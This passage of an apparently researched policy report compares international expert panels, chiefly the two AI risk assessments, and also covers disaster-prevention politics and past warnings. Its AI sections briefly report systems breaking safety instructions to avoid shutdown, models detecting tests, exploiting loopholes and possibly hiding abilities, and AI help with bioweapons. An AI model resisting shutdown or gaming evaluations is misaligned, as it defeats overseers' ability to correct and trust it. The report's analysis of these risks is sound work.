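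One draft for the proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance made a committee of 30 independent experts its decision-making body and involved governments less directly than an earlier version had, according to the Global Strategy Lab (2025), a research group. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*, gives the planned launch date as 10 December 2025, only 15 months after governments invited the organisations to set it up. The organisations had little research to guide them. Edwards and Goh, in *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, point out that few people have systematically compared existing health panels.

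The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution has progressed much more slowly. Industry uses about 350,000 chemicals, and most have little or no safety data. The UN Environment Assembly called for the panel in March 2022, and governments negotiated its founding document themselves. They missed their target of finishing in 2024 and founded the panel in Uruguay in June 2025. They had agreed that substantive decisions would require consensus and procedural ones could go to a vote.

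Neither rule helped at the first plenary session, in Geneva in February 2026, because governments had not yet adopted the full rules of procedure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the bureau, the small group that runs the panel between sessions. The Eastern European countries had more candidates than seats, and Russia opposed any vote that its candidate might lose. Colombia proposed borrowing the Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session. Saudi Arabia objected on behalf of the Asia-Pacific countries, with support from Russia, Brazil and several others.

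Some delegates compared the meeting to a funeral, and others to a circus. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on 12 of the 50 rules. They had elected a chair and most of the bureau, but had not adopted an agenda, set up a trust fund or chosen a home for the secretariat. They barely discussed the committee of experts that is meant to be the panel's scientific core.

In October 2026 representatives of 90 members discussed the rules informally in Bangkok. The panel planned to brief members on the results on 14 December to help them prepare for the resumed session, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). In November the panel still had no programme of work, as the Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (2026) shows. One observer in Geneva thought 2030 would be a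 very ambitious date for its first assessments. That would be five years after the panel's founding, whereas the climate panel published its first report two years after its own.

| Panel | First official step | Who decides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Support from a G20 expert group, 2021 | Governments, if it follows the climate panel | Proposal only |
| Drug resistance | Recommendation by a UN group, 2019 | 30 independent experts, in a 2025 draft | Launch planned for December 2025 |
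| Chemicals, waste and pollution | Environment Assembly resolution, 2022 | Member governments | Founded, but without agreed rules |

The UN's panel on nuclear war, whose text governments have no power to approve, also started quickly and had its members seven months after the General Assembly's vote. So panels seem to start sooner when governments hand the work to experts or officials. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases, and because the chemical industry is large enough to make any panel on its products contentious. A quick start also does not show whether governments will use the results. But the chemicals panel shows that government control can stop a panel's work before scientists start writing.

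### One panel or several?

A single panel could compare dangers on the same terms, which separate panels have little reason to attempt. It could also identify precautions that help against several of them. Rhodes and Kemp point out that a large asteroid, a supereruption and a nuclear war would have very similar effects, because each could cool the whole world and damage vital infrastructure. If a food reserve cost $6 billion and had expected benefits of $2 billion against eruptions and $5 billion against nuclear war, a panel on either danger alone would advise against it, but a panel on both would recommend it.

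A single panel would also be easier for small countries, which struggle to send experts to every meeting, and it could look for dangers that don't yet have their own panel.

Separate panels make it less likely that one quarrel will stop all the work. If each of five panels has an independent 30% chance of getting stuck, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 400, compared with 30% for a single panel. The real advantage is smaller, because the same governments often cause the delays. Russia and Saudi Arabia, for example, resisted both an early date for the climate reports and Colombia's motion on chemicals. Separate panels also limit the damage from public distrust. People who lost faith in a single panel because of what it said about AI might stop believing it about pandemics.

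The risks also require different amounts of diplomacy. Asteroid specialists already share observations through an international warning network, and space agencies jointly plan how to deflect an asteroid. Rhodes and Kemp thought this worked well for detection and prevention, but less well for preparing people for an impact. An assembly of 193 delegates would add little to the search for asteroids and might slow it down. A new panel would help much more with biological weapons, where the existing office has only three people.

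Most of the benefits of a single panel come from comparing risks and finding where they overlap, which is largely the job of the second working group in Bressler and Alstott's design. A small group of experts could probably do this without the rest of the proposed panel, by drawing on the separate panels' reports and publishing its own without a line-by-line vote. This group would be much easier to set up, and a dispute over one danger would not delay work on the others. But the separate panels use different thresholds and ways of expressing uncertainty, so the group would first have to persuade them all to answer the same few questions, such as how likely the danger they study is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

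## Two international assessments of AI, 2023 to 2026

Two international groups of scientists assess the risks of artificial intelligence. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Governments have no vote on the text that either group publishes. Both groups study a technology that changes within months, and a few private companies hold much of the evidence about it.

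### An IPCC for AI?

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for an AI body similar to the climate panel (IPCC). The next month Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a similar proposal in the *Financial Times*. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI could do and what its main risks were before governments wrote detailed laws. Both men had stakes in AI companies, and requiring a study before regulation also delays regulation. Some American agencies had accepted the climate panel in the 1980s partly to delay action.

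Sceptics doubted that a panel like the climate one would suit AI. That panel summarises a huge amount of published research, much of it based on long-settled physics. AI researchers had no comparable theory and could not reliably predict what a new model would be able to do. The climate also changes slowly enough for a report every five to seven years, whereas ChatGPT was less than a year old when Suleyman and Schmidt wrote. Scientists in any country can measure temperatures, but only a few companies can fully inspect the most capable AI models.

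These are good reasons not to copy the climate panel's procedures, but weaker reasons to have no assessment. Governments have to make decisions about AI even if the evidence is poor, and experts can still explain what they disagree about.

### The Chair has the last word

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, including those of the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the most advanced AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report, which would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UK AI Safety Institute, which provided the secretariat, said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the project.

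Its procedures are very different from the climate panel's, however. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, under which the Chair chose the writers and decided the scope and final wording. Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which met at least twice and commented on drafts. If the panel's members could not agree, the Chair decided. Members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but no government could force the removal of a sentence.

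The advisers are a mixture of academics and officials. Those listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* for July 2025 include a Chinese professor, Canada's chief science adviser, a Sony executive nominated by Japan and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Their job includes promoting the findings in their own countries, which may give governments some of the sense of ownership that officials get from approving the climate panel's summaries.

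An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report on 29 January 2025. The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. It had more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept.

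The second report covers fewer topics than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the new UN panel would study the wider effects.

This arrangement avoids the deadlocks of the climate panel but depends heavily on one person. Bengio has warned for years that AI could escape human control. He also leads LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that do not act on their own, and the 2026 report mentions such systems as a possible safeguard. He chose senior advisers with differing views, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will probably change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. However, their role is only advisory, and a different Chair could choose a less varied group.

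### Biological weapons and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could give detailed help with making biological and chemical weapons. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

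It is much less clear how much this raises the chance of an attack. The best evidence would come from comparing people who attempt a task with AI to people who attempt it with only the internet. Early trials found little or no benefit from AI, but a later one by Anthropic found a substantial benefit when the AI had no safeguards. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from asking volunteers to make a real weapon, so the trials use safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. Some experts think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and materials or to carry out the procedures.

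Bengio and colleagues also discuss specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules. Researchers in one study judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. This means that about one in seven of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and could be freely copied by anyone. Another study found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

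The other catastrophic risk they examine is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be deployed in a setting that gave them the opportunity. The 2026 report concluded, from evidence predating December 2025, that existing systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities but were not capable enough to cause loss of control.

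The experts disagree most about this risk. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Fairly modest disagreements about each condition can produce a very large disagreement about the outcome. Suppose a sceptic gives the three conditions chances of 20%, 10% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and a more worried expert gives them 80%, 50% and 80%. They differ by at most a factor of five on any one condition, but the sceptic's chance of disaster is 0.4% and the other expert's is 32%, or 80 times as high.

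Those figures are invented, because the report contains no real ones. Bengio and colleagues write only that opinions on the likelihood vary greatly. They could have asked their own contributors for probabilities, as the organisers of the Persuasion Tournament and the MIT study did with other experts. Separate answers for each condition would have been especially useful, because they would show whether the contributors disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave or how people will use it.

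Reassuring test results are also becoming less reliable evidence, because models now more often detect that they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well only during tests, researchers could miss a dangerous ability.

### The UN creates a panel over American objections

According to Minkara (2026), a UN advisory body spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and recommended a scientific panel. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create one, and the General Assembly set its terms on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. Each year it must publish a report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do.

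In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. According to the United Nations, Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that there had to be a vote.

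The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going far beyond its mandate and expertise and should not dictate how to govern AI, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

The panel cannot dictate anything, so the objection is weak if taken literally. But the resolution that established the panel also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings to governments. When the panel published its first report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and warned of AI advancing without shared rules, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A government that opposes international rules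 on AI could reasonably see the panel's scientific work as a first step towards them.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 shorter meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven subjects, including health, jobs, human rights and children's safety, so catastrophic risks take up only a small part of it.

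The panel warned that AI is improving faster than methods for managing its dangers, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, will obey their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

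Its strongest evidence concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software that people and automated tools had missed for years. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after they started using advanced models, they fixed 423. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic restricted access to the model.

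The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It reported that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to make them, but said science can't yet determine how large the risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Like the International AI Safety Report, it gave no probabilities for a catastrophe.

The co-chairs used stronger language than the report. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said that the risks to "our species" were too high, according to a United Nations release (2026). The report describes catastrophic outcomes as possible but does not specify how much risk to humanity is acceptable. The UN's panel on nuclear war had a similar problem with its deputy chair's remarks in 2025.

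The UN called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The International AI Safety Report, also led by Bengio, had appeared 17 months earlier, but without a mandate from the General Assembly.

Governments discussed AI at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after they received the report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how, within the same few weeks, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, also met AI executives in France, and China prepared for its own AI conference in Shanghai. The divide between the United States and China makes agreement on the science harder to act on, because companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading models.

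Guterres called the report a "downpayment". The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 and will take account of what governments said in Geneva. It has also offered to accept new tasks from governments, so they may influence which subjects it studies, though they don't approve its text.

### How the two compare

| Test | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Britain commissions it and hosts the secretariat; the Chair is ultimately responsible for the text | Members decide the text; donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
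| Breadth | Over 100 contributors; risks from the most capable AI | 40 members from all regions; benefits and risks of AI in general |
| Tail risk | Long sections on biological weapons and loss of control | Short passages on both |
| Keeping pace | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates | A yearly report, with briefs on single subjects |
| Uptake | The United States did not back the 2026 report | The United States voted against the panel |

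The UN panel looks more independent in its formal arrangements, because no single government commissioned it, no single person decides its text, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But 40 people had to reach broad agreement in about three months, which makes it easier to leave out disputed outcomes. The panel's report does not show how many members dissented or on what, though under its disclaimer no member has to endorse every point.

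The two assessments are also connected. Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel had advised on the International AI Safety Report: Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, also sat on the report's advisory panel. The UN panel cites the 2026 report for several of its main points, including the danger that evidence will arrive too late for governments to act on it. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

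The International AI Safety Report is clearly better on tail risk than the UN panel. It explains how a loss of control might come about and what would have to be true first, while the panel mostly states that the danger exists. The panel's future briefs could fill the gap. The subjects it has suggested so far include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

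Neither group examines military uses of AI in any depth. Resolution 79/325 forbids the UN panel to do so, and the International AI Safety Report has no chapter on them. Yet AI could contribute to a catastrophe by giving a false warning of a nuclear attack, or by leaving leaders less time to check a warning. The UN's other panel studies the effects of nuclear war rather than its possible causes, so this danger falls outside the main subject of all three groups.

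### A slow track and a fast one

In 2024 Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues considered how governments should organise these assessments, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argued that a single body could not do everything. A UN process can include every country, which makes its findings harder to dismiss, but negotiations between governments slow it down. Independent scientists can publish quickly and say unwelcome things, but most governments will have had little part in the work. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues therefore favoured a broad political track under the UN and a narrower scientific one, building on Bengio's report, that would publish at least every year.

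Governments have ended up with something close to this. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope as the UN panel took on the wider subject, and China takes part in both. But the expected difference in speed is hard to find in the dates:

| Stage | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agreed to it | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| First, preliminary version | May 2024 | July 2026 |
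| First full report | January 2025 | 2027 |

The scientific track took about six months from agreement to first publication, and the political track took about 21. Almost 17 of those 21 months passed before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, who then published within five months, faster than Bengio's team produced its interim report. The political track was slow because governments took a long time to set up the panel. Most of that delay should not recur now that the panel exists, unless governments reopen its mandate or fail to agree on new members when the current members' terms end in February 2029.

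The argument also depended on a UN process bringing in more governments. The UN process did bring in many countries that Bengio's report had left out, but not the United States, where companies and institutions have about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. An American official was on the scientific track's advisory panel in July 2025, but the 2026 report lists no American nominee, and Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. American scientists still work on both assessments, but having two tracks has not overcome the US government's opposition to international assessments of AI.

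A simpler arrangement may combine the advantages of both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups publish their own reports twice a year, and others as needed. Each group would release drafts as soon as it approved them, without waiting for the rest of the panel. The resolution allows briefs on single subjects, so the panel could adopt much of this without a new vote.

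### How old is the evidence?

Work on the first International AI Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult problems in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models. Bengio added a note about o3 before publication.

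The second report used evidence published before December 2025 and appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 between those dates. Mythos appeared two months after the report was published, and the report's findings on computer security were already out of date. The UN panel gives no cutoff date for its evidence, but the newest sources in its July report are from May 2026, so the report could include Mythos.

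Two months is a very short delay for an international assessment, but other delays add to it. Researchers need time to study a model before anyone can cite the results. The virology study in the February 2026 report tested o3, which had been on sale for almost ten months when the report came out. The evidence also ages after publication, so anyone who consulted the second report in December 2026 was relying on evidence at least a year old.

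One measure of progress shows how much this matters. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Since October 2024 this has doubled about every 4.6 months, according to a chart in the UN panel's report. If the trend continues, the length of task grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/4.6)

After two months the factor is about 1.35, so a report with that delay describes AI fairly well. After a year it is about 6. After five years, the climate panel's shortest usual cycle, it would be more than 8,000. The trend may not last that long, and it measures software work rather than danger. Still, it shows why the climate panel's procedures would be too slow to be useful for AI, and why even a yearly report is barely fast enough.

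In 2025, Bengio and his lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were starting to publish shorter Key Updates. The first came out in October 2025, nine months after the full report, and dealt mainly with new capabilities and their risks. The next, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

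Updates help, but a team can't review everything each time a company releases a model. The team could instead say in advance what evidence would overturn each finding. Bengio and colleagues already list the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. If they attached a test and a score to each ability, a government could check new models against the list and see when the reassuring conclusion no longer held. The tests would have to be hard for a model to recognise, or it might hide what it could do.

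### What the companies know

Both groups mainly review evidence that others have made public, and neither can demand documents from a company. Company staff can correct errors in the International AI Safety Report when they review a draft, but they need not reveal anything new. The report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which tests leading models, sometimes before release, but this does not give the writers a right to use confidential results.

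Bengio and colleagues point out that companies often disclose little about their training data and have more capable models internally than those available to the public. An assessment based on published research may therefore miss the most dangerous systems. The UN panel adds that government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. In its view, confidence in the safety of AI largely depends on developers' goodwill.

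The companies also produce much of the evidence that does become public. Anthropic ran the trial in which an AI model gave substantial help with tasks related to biological weapons, and the UN panel's account of Mythos relies largely on Anthropic and on Mozilla, which makes Firefox. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make its product look powerful. Mozilla's count of fixed bugs is relatively strong evidence because outsiders can examine the repairs, but they can't easily repeat a trial on a model version that its developer never released.

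Company promises are hard to check for the same reason. The number of AI companies with published plans for managing severe risks more than doubled in 2025, according to a release about the second Key Update by the International AI Safety Report, but nobody knew how well the plans worked. Companies set their own thresholds for holding back a model, and the UN panel found no standard outside check on whether companies follow them.

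New laws in some places now require companies to publish safety information or report serious incidents, which should give both groups more information. Trusted outside testers could also examine the inner workings of models, if companies let them. Until then, a report can at least show readers how much of its evidence comes from the industry. The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk. The UN panel does not, so its readers have to search through almost 400 references to identify them.

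## What happens to warnings when governments follow voters: the evidence to 2026

Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. One explanation is that voters reward politicians for relief and ignore preparation. If so, experts who warn of a disaster are asking politicians to spend money in a way that wins them no votes. Election results largely support this explanation, but surveys suggest that voters want prevention and seldom hear about it.

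### Votes for relief, none for preparation

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. For each county, they added up disaster damage and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. Relief mostly meant payments to people, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood defences and training for firefighters. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party. Their method compares each county with its own record and allows for national swings, so a county that often floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result.

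Disaster relief spending won votes: an increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters seemed to reward only payments to individuals, not relief that met shared needs, such as clearing debris.

Voters' short memories do not seem to be the reason. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones.

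Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Raising it by 1% over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million, and damage in the next term was then 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million:

$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37 saved for each dollar spent.

A flood wall keeps working after that term, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 6% a year allowed for wear and 4% for interest, the estimated total saving is about $15 per dollar spent.

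People often quote the $15 without its margin of error. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% alone means the total could be from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return on a dollar. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments probably did the most useful ones first, so the next dollar might save less. But it counts only property and crops, not lives.

A major disaster can make voters care about preparation for a while. California's water officials called the state's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. Voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control the next year, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, although most of the planned work would not directly protect the county. But in New Orleans, interest soon faded. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees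 and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their main concern. The two polls asked different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large fall.

### Voters who say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short point out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that election results do not measure what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also preferred prevention.

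The survey also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. This governor gained support compared with one who had not increased spending, and the gain was 3.3 times as large if the money went to prevention rather than relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

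People can favor prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters. Voters had passed 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75% of legislatures' general-election measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%, so this shows that prevention is about as popular as other proposals, not more so.

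The survey and the election results are compatible if voters seldom hear about prevention. Television crews film the president handing out aid after a flood, but few film a drainage project. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, which a real voter might never learn. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to advertise a new flood wall.

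Project Impact, an American programme, gives some support to this explanation. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders, so people were likely to notice it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

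A survey that describes a governor by a single decision also exaggerates how much that decision matters. In a real election, the same voter has opinions about schools, crime and the governor's party. The evidence so far suggests that prevention is popular when people notice it but seldom decides how they vote.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Floods happen often enough for people to remember them. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes why catastrophes that almost never happen are harder to prevent. The title adapts the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to manage a fishery, but not to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

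Wiener gives three main reasons for the neglect of these dangers. People have no past examples to bring them to mind. They also become numb to very large numbers of victims. And threats of punishment deter people less than usual, because a big enough disaster might destroy the courts.

Experts usually worry less than the public, as Slovic found with nuclear power, but Wiener finds that they worry more about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best argument for acting early against these catastrophes is that nobody can learn from experience. He considers this a better argument than scientific uncertainty, which also applies to many ordinary risks. He also wants careful analysis before governments act, because a precaution against one catastrophe could cause another.

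### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

The public and specialists see extinction differently for reasons besides lack of experience. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim that the death of everyone is far worse than the death of nearly everyone. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

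A catastrophe that killed 80% of the 8 billion people now alive would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and one that killed everyone would cause 1.6 billion more. Someone who thinks the difference between 80% and 100% is bigger than the difference between none and 80% must therefore care about something besides those deaths, such as the people who would never be born. Only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample thought it was bigger.

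Different versions of the question changed the answers:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

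The figures suggest that people concentrate on the immediate suffering and think little about the distant future unless somebody mentions it. But the reminder persuaded only half of the British sample and fewer Americans. Many people seem to have understood the argument but disagreed with it or doubted that the future would be good. Experts can't correct such views by supplying more facts.

This matters less for policy than it might seem. In an earlier study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of Americans thought extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that it should be prevented.

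*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

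The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Such estimates depend heavily on wording, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked for odds instead of percentages. Americans thought the chance would have to rise to 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and Chinese participants said 40%.

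Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet these participants gave extinction no higher priority relative to health care and the other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change priorities either. Publishing better probabilities may therefore help officials without creating much public demand for action.

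### Four warnings

The record of actual warnings is short, and the cases differ in many ways. The table covers four of them.

| Case | What experts said | What the public felt | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic is possible | Aware of it, but divided over vaccination | Vaccinated more than 40 million people |
| L'Aquila, 2009 | A large earthquake is unlikely but possible | Frightened by months of tremors | Reassured residents |
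| Asteroids, since 1990 | A search is cheap and feasible | Interested, with little opposition | Paid for a search |
| COVID-19 | No country is fully prepared | Little demand for preparation beforehand | Prepared unevenly |

### Swine flu: acting on a pandemic that never came

In February 1976, doctors found a new flu virus at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic and had infected more than 200 recruits. In March, the government's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole country, and President Gerald Ford accepted his advice. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two of the officials responsible, recounts their memo's argument that the government could "tolerate unnecessary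 health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

Officials led public opinion on the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme rather than following it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, cites a Gallup poll from August 1976 in which 93% of Americans had heard of the programme but only 53% intended to get the vaccine. The assistant secretary for health had hoped for 95%.

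Vaccination began in October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after getting their injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people of that age got the vaccine, 100 or more would die within a day by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC should have predicted such a scare and told reporters about it in advance.

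The programme ended because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives a rate of about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be some 450 cases among 45 million people. That harm would have been small compared with the harm from a severe pandemic, but the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

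Whether the public lost trust is less clear. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines. But Neustadt and Fineberg, writing much closer to the events, thought the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. They found the worst damage among doctors, journalists, politicians and the officials themselves, who remembered the programme as a fiasco. That could still affect the next warning, because these people decide whether to pass it on.

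The programme also shows the harm in refusing to give a probability. In July, after months without a new case, Ford asked whether anything had changed. The assistant secretary replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the danger was falling every week, but Ford had no estimate that would show the decline, so he had no reason to reconsider.

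In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have decided separately whether to order the vaccine and when to use it. They had to order it quickly, but they could have waited to use it until a second outbreak of an agreed size. Sencer and his colleagues feared that if they waited, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Edwin Kilbourne, who had advised Ford, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Some sceptical state officials said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak. If they were right, waiting would have been reasonable only against a virus that took longer than two months to spread, and nobody knew whether this one would.

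### L'Aquila: the danger of reassurance

By March 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened the people of L'Aquila, in central Italy. A local technician added to the alarm by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March, six scientists and a senior civil protection official met in the city to discuss the danger. The official told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. This reasoning was unsound. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some victims said the reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors.

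In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed those decisions in 2015.

The prosecutors accused the group of assessing the danger badly and reassuring people, though many scientists abroad understood the trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Suppose small tremors raise the chance of a large earthquake in the next week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. An expert could truthfully call it unlikely in both cases, but the danger is 50 times higher, and some people would want to sleep in their cars. Giving residents both numbers would let them decide for themselves.

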